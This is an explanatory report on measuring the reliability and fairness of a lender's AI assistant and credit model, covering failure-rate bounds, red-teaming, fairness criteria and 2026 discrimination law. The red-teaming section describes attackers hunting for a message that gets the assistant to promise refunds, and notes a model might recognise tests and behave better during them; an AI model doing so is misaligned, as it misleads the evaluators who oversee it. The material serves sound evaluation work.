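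A program can detect some failures without anyone having to judge them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, reports the violations that a program can verify as a minimum count, separately from those that depend on an AI grader. The lender could similarly use a filter to check amounts against the fee table, so the grader would only have to judge whether the assistant picked the right fee.

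### Tests that resemble one another

Conversations drawn at random from the year's records count as independent tests, even if all the wrong fees occurred in one week, because every draw has the same chance of landing in that week. Questions written for testing are usually not independent. For example, a set of 3,000 may be 300 questions in ten wordings each, and an assistant that gets one wording right will probably get the other nine right too.

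Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of wordings per question, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With ten wordings and a ρ of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 1,580 independent tests, and the bound rises to 0.19%. If all ten wordings always gave the same result, the tests would count as 300 and the bound would be 1%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for a published figure.

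Failures that cluster around a few questions are a sign that the test results depend on one another. A test with no failures can't show this pattern, so an assessor has to ask how the testers wrote the questions. Dependence matters more when a system is very reliable. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

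A language model's answers to the same question vary, so repeating the question can reveal failures that a single try misses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on a small model under 20 different settings and found that a single try disagreed with the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 82% of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three tries, and a few combinations accounted for most of the failures. If a question is especially important, such as "What happens if I miss a payment?", the lender should ask it many times. To estimate the overall failure rate, the lender will usually learn more from 3,000 different conversations than from 1,000 tried three times each.

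### Different customers and a different model

A clean result on one set of questions places no limit on failures in another, unless there is some reason to think the two sets are alike, because all the failures could lie in questions the testers left out. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The designers meant the prompts to imitate attackers, so this difference is not a flaw, but a lender could not use them to estimate how its assistant treats ordinary customers.

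A random sample of last year's conversations represents last year's customers, but next year interest rates may rise and more people may ask about missed payments. The lender can detect this by comparing the topics of live conversations with those in the sample every month. If the share of customers in difficulty doubles to 4% and the sample was stratified, the lender can recalculate the overall bound with the new weights without reviewing more conversations.

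The bound also stops applying when the supplier changes the language model. Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the lender should ask the assistant the same few hundred questions every day. A sudden shift in the answers suggests that something has changed.

A repair changes the system too. Suppose a tester finds a wrong fee, an engineer corrects the assistant's instructions, and the team wants to count the 2,999 clean conversations towards the repaired version. Littlewood and Strigini warned against this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original it might be. They saw only one way to gain confidence in a repair, which was to run the repaired system for a long time without failure. Rerunning the same 3,000 tests would not provide that confidence, because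 the engineer has now seen the one that failed.

However the lender responds to a failure, it should record what kind it was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. They found that logs which record a failure, but not whether the software missed a danger or braked for nothing, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A lender's log that records only "wrong fee" has the same defect, because it doesn't show whether the customer paid more than the quoted fee, such as £25 instead of £12, or paid less, which is better for the customer.

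### People who attack the assistant

All these bounds apply only to customers who are not trying to make the assistant fail. If one message in a million gets it to promise a refund, ordinary customers will send that message about twice a year, but a fraudster who finds it can send it repeatedly. Many accounts sending the same odd wording would be a sign of such an attack.

The lender can prepare for attackers by hiring people to attack the assistant first, which is called red-teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, one that a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss. An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret. Kaur argues that a campaign in which an expert tries a hundred messages, each building on the last, counts as one test, not a hundred. The campaign's value as evidence depends on how often it would succeed against an unsafe assistant and how often against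 an acceptable one. If those success rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it reduces the odds by only a third.

Few organisations know these figures for their own red team. The lender could estimate the first by planting a weakness in a copy of the assistant and seeing how often the team finds it. The second is harder to estimate because it requires an assistant that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the model can recognise a test and behaves better during it, the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. At best, the lender can claim something like "Four separate teams, each with a week and full knowledge of our fee rules, failed to obtain a false promise of a refund." This is useful to a director, but nobody can turn it into a rate of failure among customers.

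### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Engineers faced the problem in the bottom row of the table long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testing would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

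Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should put the chance that it will run for as long again without failing at 50%. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 conversations without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also have none is about 50%, and the chance of a whole year without a wrong fee is about 0.15%.

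Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers removed more faults. That improvement of less than four times took nearly twelve times as much testing.

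Butler and Finelli did allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that a computer can test quickly. The lender's credit model is such a system. At 1,000 applications a second, a computer could run 3 million through the model in under an hour, and a program could check each decision against the rule on repayments. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, but that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their original paper. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. It is much lower for the assistant than for the credit model, because marking the assistant's answers takes judgement.

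Adding a second model to check the first reduces failures by as much as multiplying their error rates suggests only if the two fail independently. If the assistant states a wrong fee once in 1,000 conversations and the second model misses one wrong fee in 1,000, independence would mean that a wrong fee reaches a customer once in a million conversations. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, and a fee that depends on an ambiguous payment date could well cause both language models to err. To show that joint failures are as rare as one in a million, the lender would need about 3 million tests, as many as it would need to show that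 rate for a single model. A second model is still worth having, but the lender has to measure the pair together.

### What earlier evidence adds

The remaining way to strengthen a claim is to use evidence from before the tests. Bayesian inference does this by giving each possible failure rate a starting probability and updating it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which hardly anyone can justify in full.

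Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000." The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits her statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim. If she has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, then after *n* clean tests she can be at least this confident that the rate is at most *p*:

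θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system fails at rate ε, the highest her statement permits, and a bad system fails at a rate just above *p*, where it is hardest to tell apart from a good one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who already has 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer needs only 69 million. If she has only 10% confidence in that, she needs 476 million, more than if she had ignored her earlier evidence and used the ordinary calculation.

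If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the lender needs about 830 clean conversations with 90% prior confidence, but about 5,700 with 10%. Whether 830 is enough therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 90% is justified.

A good record on earlier projects is one possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier products, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give about 92%. But the assessor must know that all ten met the target, and the new product must be of the same kind, which an assistant built on a new language model may not be. A proof that the fee-table filter works is better evidence, but it covers only one type of wrong fee, and the assessor would still need a reason to think the other types are rare.

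This prior statement alone can never support a bound below 1 in 10,000, however many clean tests follow, because it gives no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than that. If the assessor relies on it and assumes that no assistant could do better than one wrong fee in a million, a single failure raises the number of tests needed from 830 to about 7,700, compared with 4,700 under the ordinary method.

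The method can also use evidence from an old version to support a new one, if the assessor can estimate how likely the new version is to be no worse. Suppose the supplier updates the model after the first version has passed its 830 tests. If the assessor is 99% confident that the update is no worse, the lender needs about 240 more clean conversations. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 2,200, far more than the original 830, because her 90% confidence was in the old model and she has only the supplier's claim about the new one.

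## Deciding what "unbiased" means for a financial decision

The lender can count wrong fees because everyone agrees what a wrong fee is, but people don't agree on what makes a loan decision biased. Researchers have proposed several reasonable definitions and proved that a useful credit model usually cannot satisfy them all, so the lender has to choose among them and defend its choice. Discrimination law constrains that choice, and in the US the federal rules changed substantially in 2026.

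### Five definitions

The first three definitions compare two groups, A and B. The notation P(x | y) means the share of people with property y who also have property x.

Equal approval rates, also called statistical parity, means that the model approves the same share of each group:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

This definition takes no account of whether people would repay. The second one does. Equal error rates means that the model makes each of its two kinds of mistake equally often in both groups:

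P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Calibration within groups means that a score has the same meaning whoever receives it. If the model gives applicants a 10% chance of default, about 10% of them should default in each group. For every score *s*:

P(default | score *s*, A) = P(default | score *s*, B) = *s*

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the scores alone. It therefore does not depend on where the lender sets its cut-off.

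The other two definitions concern individuals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012: similar applicants should get similar scores. If *d*(x, y) measures how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for repayment, and *L* is a fixed number, then for every pair:

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ *L* × *d*(x, y)

The difficulty is choosing *d*. Somebody has to decide whether six years in one job is similar to six years interrupted by maternity leave, and that decision largely determines what counts as fair, which the definition was supposed to do.

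Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that an applicant would have received the same score if she had belonged to the other group:

score(applicant, had she been in A) = score(applicant, had she been in B)

Testing whether a woman would have received the same lending decision if she had been a man means changing more than the sex on her application form, because her job, income and borrowing history might have been different too. The test therefore needs a model of how sex affects each of them, and the lender's data cannot fully confirm that model.

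### One model, judged three ways

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default. In both groups, the model refuses 60% of the applicants who would default, and half of all the applicants it refuses would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 120 |
| Good payers refused | 60 | 120 |
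| Share of good payers refused | 6.7% | 15% |
| Approval rate | 88% | 76% |

A good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be rejected as one in group A, and group B's approval rate is only 0.86 times group A's. A director who saw only the 60% and the 50% would think that the model treated the groups alike.

The different default rates cause these gaps. If a share *d* of a group would default, the model catches a share *c* of them, and a share *r* of its refusals are right, then:

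share of good payers refused = *d*/(1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *c*

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If *c* and *r* are the same in both groups, the result can be equal only if the default rates are equal, the refusals are never wrong, or the model identifies no defaulters.

If the lender removed one gap, another would open. To cut wrongful refusals in group B to 6.7% while still catching 60% of the group's defaulters, the model would have to refuse 53 good payers there instead of 120. About 69% of refusals in group B would then be correct, compared with 50% in group A, so applicants in group A could complain that the lender refuses them on weaker evidence.

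Alternatively, the lender could equalise approval rates by refusing only 120 people in group B. If half of those refusals were right, it would lend to 140 people in that group who default, up from 80. Some of the extra loans would help people who had been wrongly refused before, but a default harms the borrower as well as the lender.

### The general result

A public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, involved a similar conflict. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explained in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* how both sides could be right.

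"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers calibration within groups together with two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores. In lending terms, the average score among defaulters should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score among good payers. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same default rate.

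A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its default rate *d*. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of good payers, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then in each group:

*dx* + (1 − *d*)*y* = *d*

which rearranges to

*y* = (1 − *x*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

For group A, *d*/(1 − *d*) is 1/9, and for group B it is 1/4. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The model would then have to score every defaulter at 100% and every good payer at 0%, which no real credit model does.

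Equal default rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. A lender could then meet them by giving everybody the same score, but that score would be useless for lending. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates.

The theorem applies to any scoring method, including a loan officer's judgement, even if the scorer never sees which group an applicant belongs to. Removing ethnicity from the credit model's inputs therefore does not avoid the conflict.

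The lender can still reduce the gaps by finding a more accurate model, so the theorem is not a reason to stop looking for one. If 75% of the model's refusals were right instead of 50%, and it still caught 60% of defaulters, it would wrongly refuse 2.2% of good payers in group A and 5% in group B. The gap would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.8, although good payers in group B would still be more than twice as likely to be refused.

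### Whether fairness requires these criteria

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of the group criteria are not necessary for fairness. He imagined people in two rooms, each person holding a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reports the chance on the label and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It uses the only relevant fact about each coin and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could treat anybody unfairly.

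Yet the algorithm can violate the criteria. Suppose the first room has ten coins with a 60% chance of heads and ten with 40%, while the second has ten with 90% and ten with 10%. On average, ten coins in each room will land tails, and the algorithm will have wrongly predicted heads for four of them in the first room but only one in the second. Other mixtures of coins produce different rates of predicted heads, which correspond to different approval rates. Hedden rejected every criterion he examined except calibration within groups.

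Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues replied in "People are not coins" (2022) that a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. The label on a coin describes that coin, but a credit model scores an applicant by how other people with similar records behaved, and they argued that this difference matters morally. Suppose members of group B have shorter credit histories, so the model is worse at telling good payers from bad ones in that group. A good payer in group B then suffers for other people's defaults more often than one in group A.

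Someone who agrees with Hedden could answer that the unfairness in this case lies in the thin data, and that the unequal error rates are only a symptom. A lender would still want to know about the symptom. It seems sensible to treat a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate the model, not as proof that it is unfair.

Calibration is a reasonable minimum, but it is far from enough. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B default on their loans. A model that gave every applicant their group's default rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated within each group. With a cut-off at 15%, it would refuse everyone in group B, however good their finances.

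### When the recorded outcome is biased

So far we have assumed that the lender knows who really defaults. In practice it knows only what its staff recorded, and none of the five definitions would reveal bias in those records.

Suppose 20% of borrowers in each group fall badly behind. Staff offer a payment plan to half of these borrowers in group A and to none in group B, and the lender does not record a default for anyone on a plan. The recorded default rates are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, the same as in the example above, although borrowers in both groups fell behind equally often.

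A model trained on these records will learn that group B is twice as risky. It can pass a calibration test, because the test compares its scores with the same records. Error rates based on them will be misleading too. Comparing approval rates would show a gap, but not that the lender's own staff had caused it. Individual fairness does not help if the measure of similarity relies on the recorded defaults. Counterfactual fairness tests how the score depends on the applicant's group, not whether "default" means the same thing for everyone.

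The tools that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss have a similar weakness. They predict whether someone will be arrested again, and police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. In lending, prices can also distort the outcomes being predicted. If the lender charges members of group B more interest, their repayments are larger, and some will default as a result. To find such problems, somebody has to examine how the lender sets prices, offers help and decides what to record.

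### The US rule of July 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as giving women lower scores because they are women. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A rule against lending in certain postcodes might have a disparate impact, even unintentionally, if it excluded far more Black applicants than white ones.

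The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. For nearly fifty years, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Under disparate impact, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need and the lender had no "less discriminatory alternative", meaning a less harmful way to meet that need reasonably as well.

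The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, removed this test effective 21 July 2026. A neutral criterion now breaks the regulation only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal. Most came from individuals, and most opposed it.

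The CFPB's main reason, given in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is the wording of the Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, which was at issue in that case, forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on grounds such as race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB does not read that phrase as referring to consequences. The old regulation relied instead on reports that congressional committees wrote in the 1970s.

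The agency also worries that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider race, which could raise constitutional problems, and discourages them from using AI models that might widen access to credit. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog sympathetic to the rule, adds that lenders will find the narrower standard more predictable.

Critics dispute this reading of the Act. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in that judgment. NCLC also finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the Act for fifty years while Congress amended it several times without objecting.

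The critics' best argument also comes from the *Inclusive Communities* judgment, in which the Court held that a second section of the Fair Housing Act, covering home loans, allows disparate-impact claims even though that section does not mention consequences. The CFPB replies that the same section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims were possible, and that the credit law contains nothing similar. This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the appraiser exemption.

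The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts assumed that it does, and two others found that it does, with little analysis. Borrowers can still sue under the Act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains, and judges do not have to defer to the CFPB's interpretation.

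Critics also told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The agency answered that deliberately using stand-ins for race remains illegal, and that Congress chose any gap in protection beyond that. But a credit model has no intentions, and it can learn to rely on patterns that disadvantage one group without any developer noticing. A lender that never measures differences in outcomes between groups would also be harder to accuse of intending them.

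The CFPB's concern about race also has some basis, because a lender that compares models by their effects on racial groups is taking race into account, even though it then applies the same model to every applicant. Lenders asked the agency to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographic make-up to check for discrimination, but it declined to add this to the rule.

### What still applies in the US

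The new rule leaves disparate-impact claims available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act. It matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Other federal agencies are also retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims.

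State laws still apply to these loans. Consumer Finance Monitor lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states whose regulators can pursue lenders for discriminatory effects. Greenberg Traurig notes that New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders on the day the CFPB published its rule, reminding them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

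New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to overturn it on 3 September 2026, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association claims the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without having to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also objects that a lender must prove that no less-discriminatory alternative existed. If this description is accurate, a lender could face a claim over a gap that does not appear in its own applicant data.

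The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the CFPB's rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the agency took improper shortcuts in making it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A national lender that stopped checking for disparate impact now would be relying on the rule to survive these cases, and could still be liable under state law.

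### The UK and the EU

The UK's Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A claimant has to show that a lender applies a practice to everyone and that it puts her and others who share her protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The lender then has to show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but a model may not be a proportionate means if another model would avoid them nearly as well and disadvantage the group less.

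In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided that claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. The case concerned a civil service test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. By the same reasoning, the lender could not defend its credit model by arguing that nobody knows what causes the gap.

To find a gap between ethnic groups, a lender needs to know or estimate its applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data, so a lender that checks for discrimination might risk breaching privacy rules. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. These developers' main duties under the Act now start in December 2027.

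Amendments published in July 2026 extend this legal basis to AI systems and models more widely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A firm may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would do. It must also restrict access to the data and delete them promptly. The amendments remove one excuse for not checking for bias, but Orrick notes that they do not require firms to check.

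### What a fairness claim has to name

"Our credit model is unbiased" could mean any of the things above. The lender might instead write:

"In 2026, version 4 of our credit model approved Black applicants for personal loans at no less than 85% of the rate for white applicants. The remaining gap reflects differences in income and existing debt. We tested 40 alternative models, and none narrowed the gap without raising our losses by more than 2%."

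An outsider can check each part of this claim. It specifies the groups, so a critic can ask about those it leaves out, such as Black women. It also specifies the decision, which matters because one model could approve two groups equally often while another system charges one of them more. For the assistant, the decision might be whether to mention a payment plan to a customer who has fallen behind.

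The claim also names a criterion, approval rates, and a tolerance of 85%. Neither the theorem nor the law determines these choices, so the lender has to explain them. Approval rates are a natural starting point for a disparate-impact claim, but they do not measure how many applicants who would have repaid are rejected by the model.

The last two sentences of the claim are the justification. An auditor can recompute the effect of income and debt, and ask whether 40 models were enough and why a 2% rise in losses was too much. The methods used to measure the gap and search for alternatives affect how convincing the answers are.

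The model in the example has an approval ratio of 0.86, so it would meet the 85% tolerance. But it would fail a test requiring that wrongful refusal rates differ by no more than five percentage points, because they differ by 8.3. The lender should therefore fix its criterion and tolerance before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick the ones its model passes.

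## Testing a credit model for bias

The lender claims that version 4 of its credit model approves Black applicants at no less than 85% of the rate for white applicants. To check this, the lender has to know which applicants are Black, which it often doesn't know.

### Estimating who belongs to which group

US lenders must record the race of mortgage applicants, but federal rules generally forbid them to ask people who apply for other loans. Many therefore estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009. BISG starts from census figures on the race of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

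P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The last term is the share of the group's national population that lives in the applicant's area. The symbol ∝ means that we calculate the product for each group and then scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, leaving other groups aside. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 6 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for white. The estimated chance that she is Black is therefore 1.2/3.6, or one in three, compared with 60% from her surname alone.

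Errors in these estimates distort the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose the model approves 88% of white applicants and 76% of Black applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points. Of the applicants that BISG labels Black, 75% are Black, and of those it labels white, 95% are white. If the labeling errors are unrelated to creditworthiness, the measured approval rates are 87.4% for applicants labeled white and 79% for those labeled Black. The measured gap is therefore 8.4 points, or 70% of the true gap.

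BISG's mistakes are probably related to creditworthiness, and in that case they can overstate the gap in approval rates. BISG tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and these people may be better off than average. Suppose 600 of 1,000 Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, where the model approves 70% of them, and the other 400 live elsewhere, where it approves 85%. If BISG labels only the 600 as Black and groups the 400 with 9,600 white applicants, the measured gap is about 18 points.

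Analysts can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each applicant a single race, so that the woman above counts as one third of a Black applicant and two thirds of a white one. The estimated approval gap is still wrong if approval rates differ by race among people with the same surname and area. A lender that also offers mortgages can test the method on its mortgage applicants, whose race it knows, although they may not resemble personal loan applicants.

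### Measuring the gap

The approval-rate ratio here is 76% divided by 88%, or 0.86. Analysts often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This four-fifths convention comes from guidelines that US employment regulators issued in 1978, and it isn't a legal limit in lending.

The four-fifths rule also works badly when approval rates are very high or very low. A model that approves 99% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it refuses Black applicants twenty times as often. A model that approves 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point.

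The standardised mean difference compares scores instead of decisions. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). If white applicants average 640 and Black applicants 610, and the standard deviation is 100, the result is 0.3. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

This measure can reveal a problem that the ratio hides. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with that spread. A cut-off that approves 88% of white applicants will approve about 81% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.92. If the lender becomes more cautious in a recession and approves only half of white applicants, it will approve about 38% of Black applicants, and the ratio will drop to 0.76 even though the scores haven't changed.

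Analysts compare applicants with similar finances to test whether the model treats them alike, which none of these figures shows. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, found that the risk factors researchers could observe explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. Risk factors they could not observe directly explained at least some of the remaining gap of one or two percentage points.

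New York's financial regulator relied on such a comparison when it investigated the Apple Card, after customers complained on social media in 2019 that its issuer, Goldman Sachs, treated women worse than men. According to Crowdfund Insider (2021), the regulator examined underwriting data on about 400,000 New York applicants, along with thousands of pages of records and interviews. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. According to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes.

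The comparison is strong evidence against the complaint that the bank judged women more harshly than men with the same finances. It does not show that women got as much credit as men overall, and it does not address race. It also takes the credit characteristics as given. If women have shorter credit histories because accounts were in their husbands' names, adjusting for credit history removes that disadvantage from the measured gap, even though the women still face it.

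### Errors among repaid loans

The lender can also check how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. It can run the original applications for repaid loans through the model and count the refusals in each group.

This test can be worthless if the lender tests version 4 on the loans that version 4 approved. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 6.7% of good payers in group A and 15% in group B. The lender would find no wrongful refusals in either group, because nobody the model refused had a loan to repay.

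Testing a new version on those loans is more informative, but only about the kinds of people who got them. Suppose version 4 refused nearly everyone in group B with a short credit history. Version 5 could refuse all of them and still look fair in the test. The lender can spot this problem by comparing group B's applicants with its borrowers. If 30% of the applicants have short histories but only 3% of the borrowers do, the lender learns almost nothing from the test about how version 5 treats that 30%.

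The best remedy is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. If the lender approved a random one in twenty of the applicants just below the cut-off, it would learn within a year or two how many of them repay. Some would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender, so the loans should be small. Checking credit-bureau records is cheaper, but it works only for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere.

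*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that approval gaps do not have this problem. The lender knows whom it approved as soon as it decides. This is a practical reason to start with approval rates, even for someone who thinks error rates matter more.

### How many applicants the test needs

A gap in a small sample may be due to chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size they care about (the test's "power"). If the two approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applicants needed in each group is approximately:

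*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 80% and 78%, the formula gives about 6,500.

| Approval rates | Gap | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 10 points | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 5 points | 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | 2 points | 6,500 |
| 80% and 79% | 1 point | 25,600 |

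Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Errors in estimating race also increase the sample needed. If the random BISG errors described above shrink the measured gap from 2 points to 1.4, the lender needs about 13,000 applicants per group.

With 200,000 applications a year, the lender has plenty of data on large groups, but it may have only 600 applications from Black women over 60. Even if it compares them with a very large group, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. The test could therefore show "no significant difference" for these women even if there is a gap that the lender would find unacceptable in a larger group. The report should give the range of gaps that are consistent with the data. The lender can narrow that range by combining several years of applications, provided the model has not changed.

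Testing many groups increases the risk of false positives. With 20 independent comparisons and no true gaps, at least one will look significant at the 5% level about 64% of the time. In very large samples, even trivial gaps are statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants per group, a gap of half a percentage point will usually be significant. The lender therefore needs a threshold for how large a gap matters as well as a test for whether it is real.

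It should write down both, and its choice of measure, before it runs the test. A biased model with a 70% chance of failing each of three independent measures will pass at least one about 66% of the time. An auditor should be suspicious of a measure that does not appear in the test plan, or of a tolerance just below the result, like the lender's 85%.

### Inputs that stand in for race

Even after a lender removes race from a model, other inputs can still reveal it. To look for such proxies, the lender can try to predict applicants' race from each input. If an input predicts race well, the lender can then check whether it also predicts repayment among people of the same race. If it doesn't, it probably adds little to the model except information about race.

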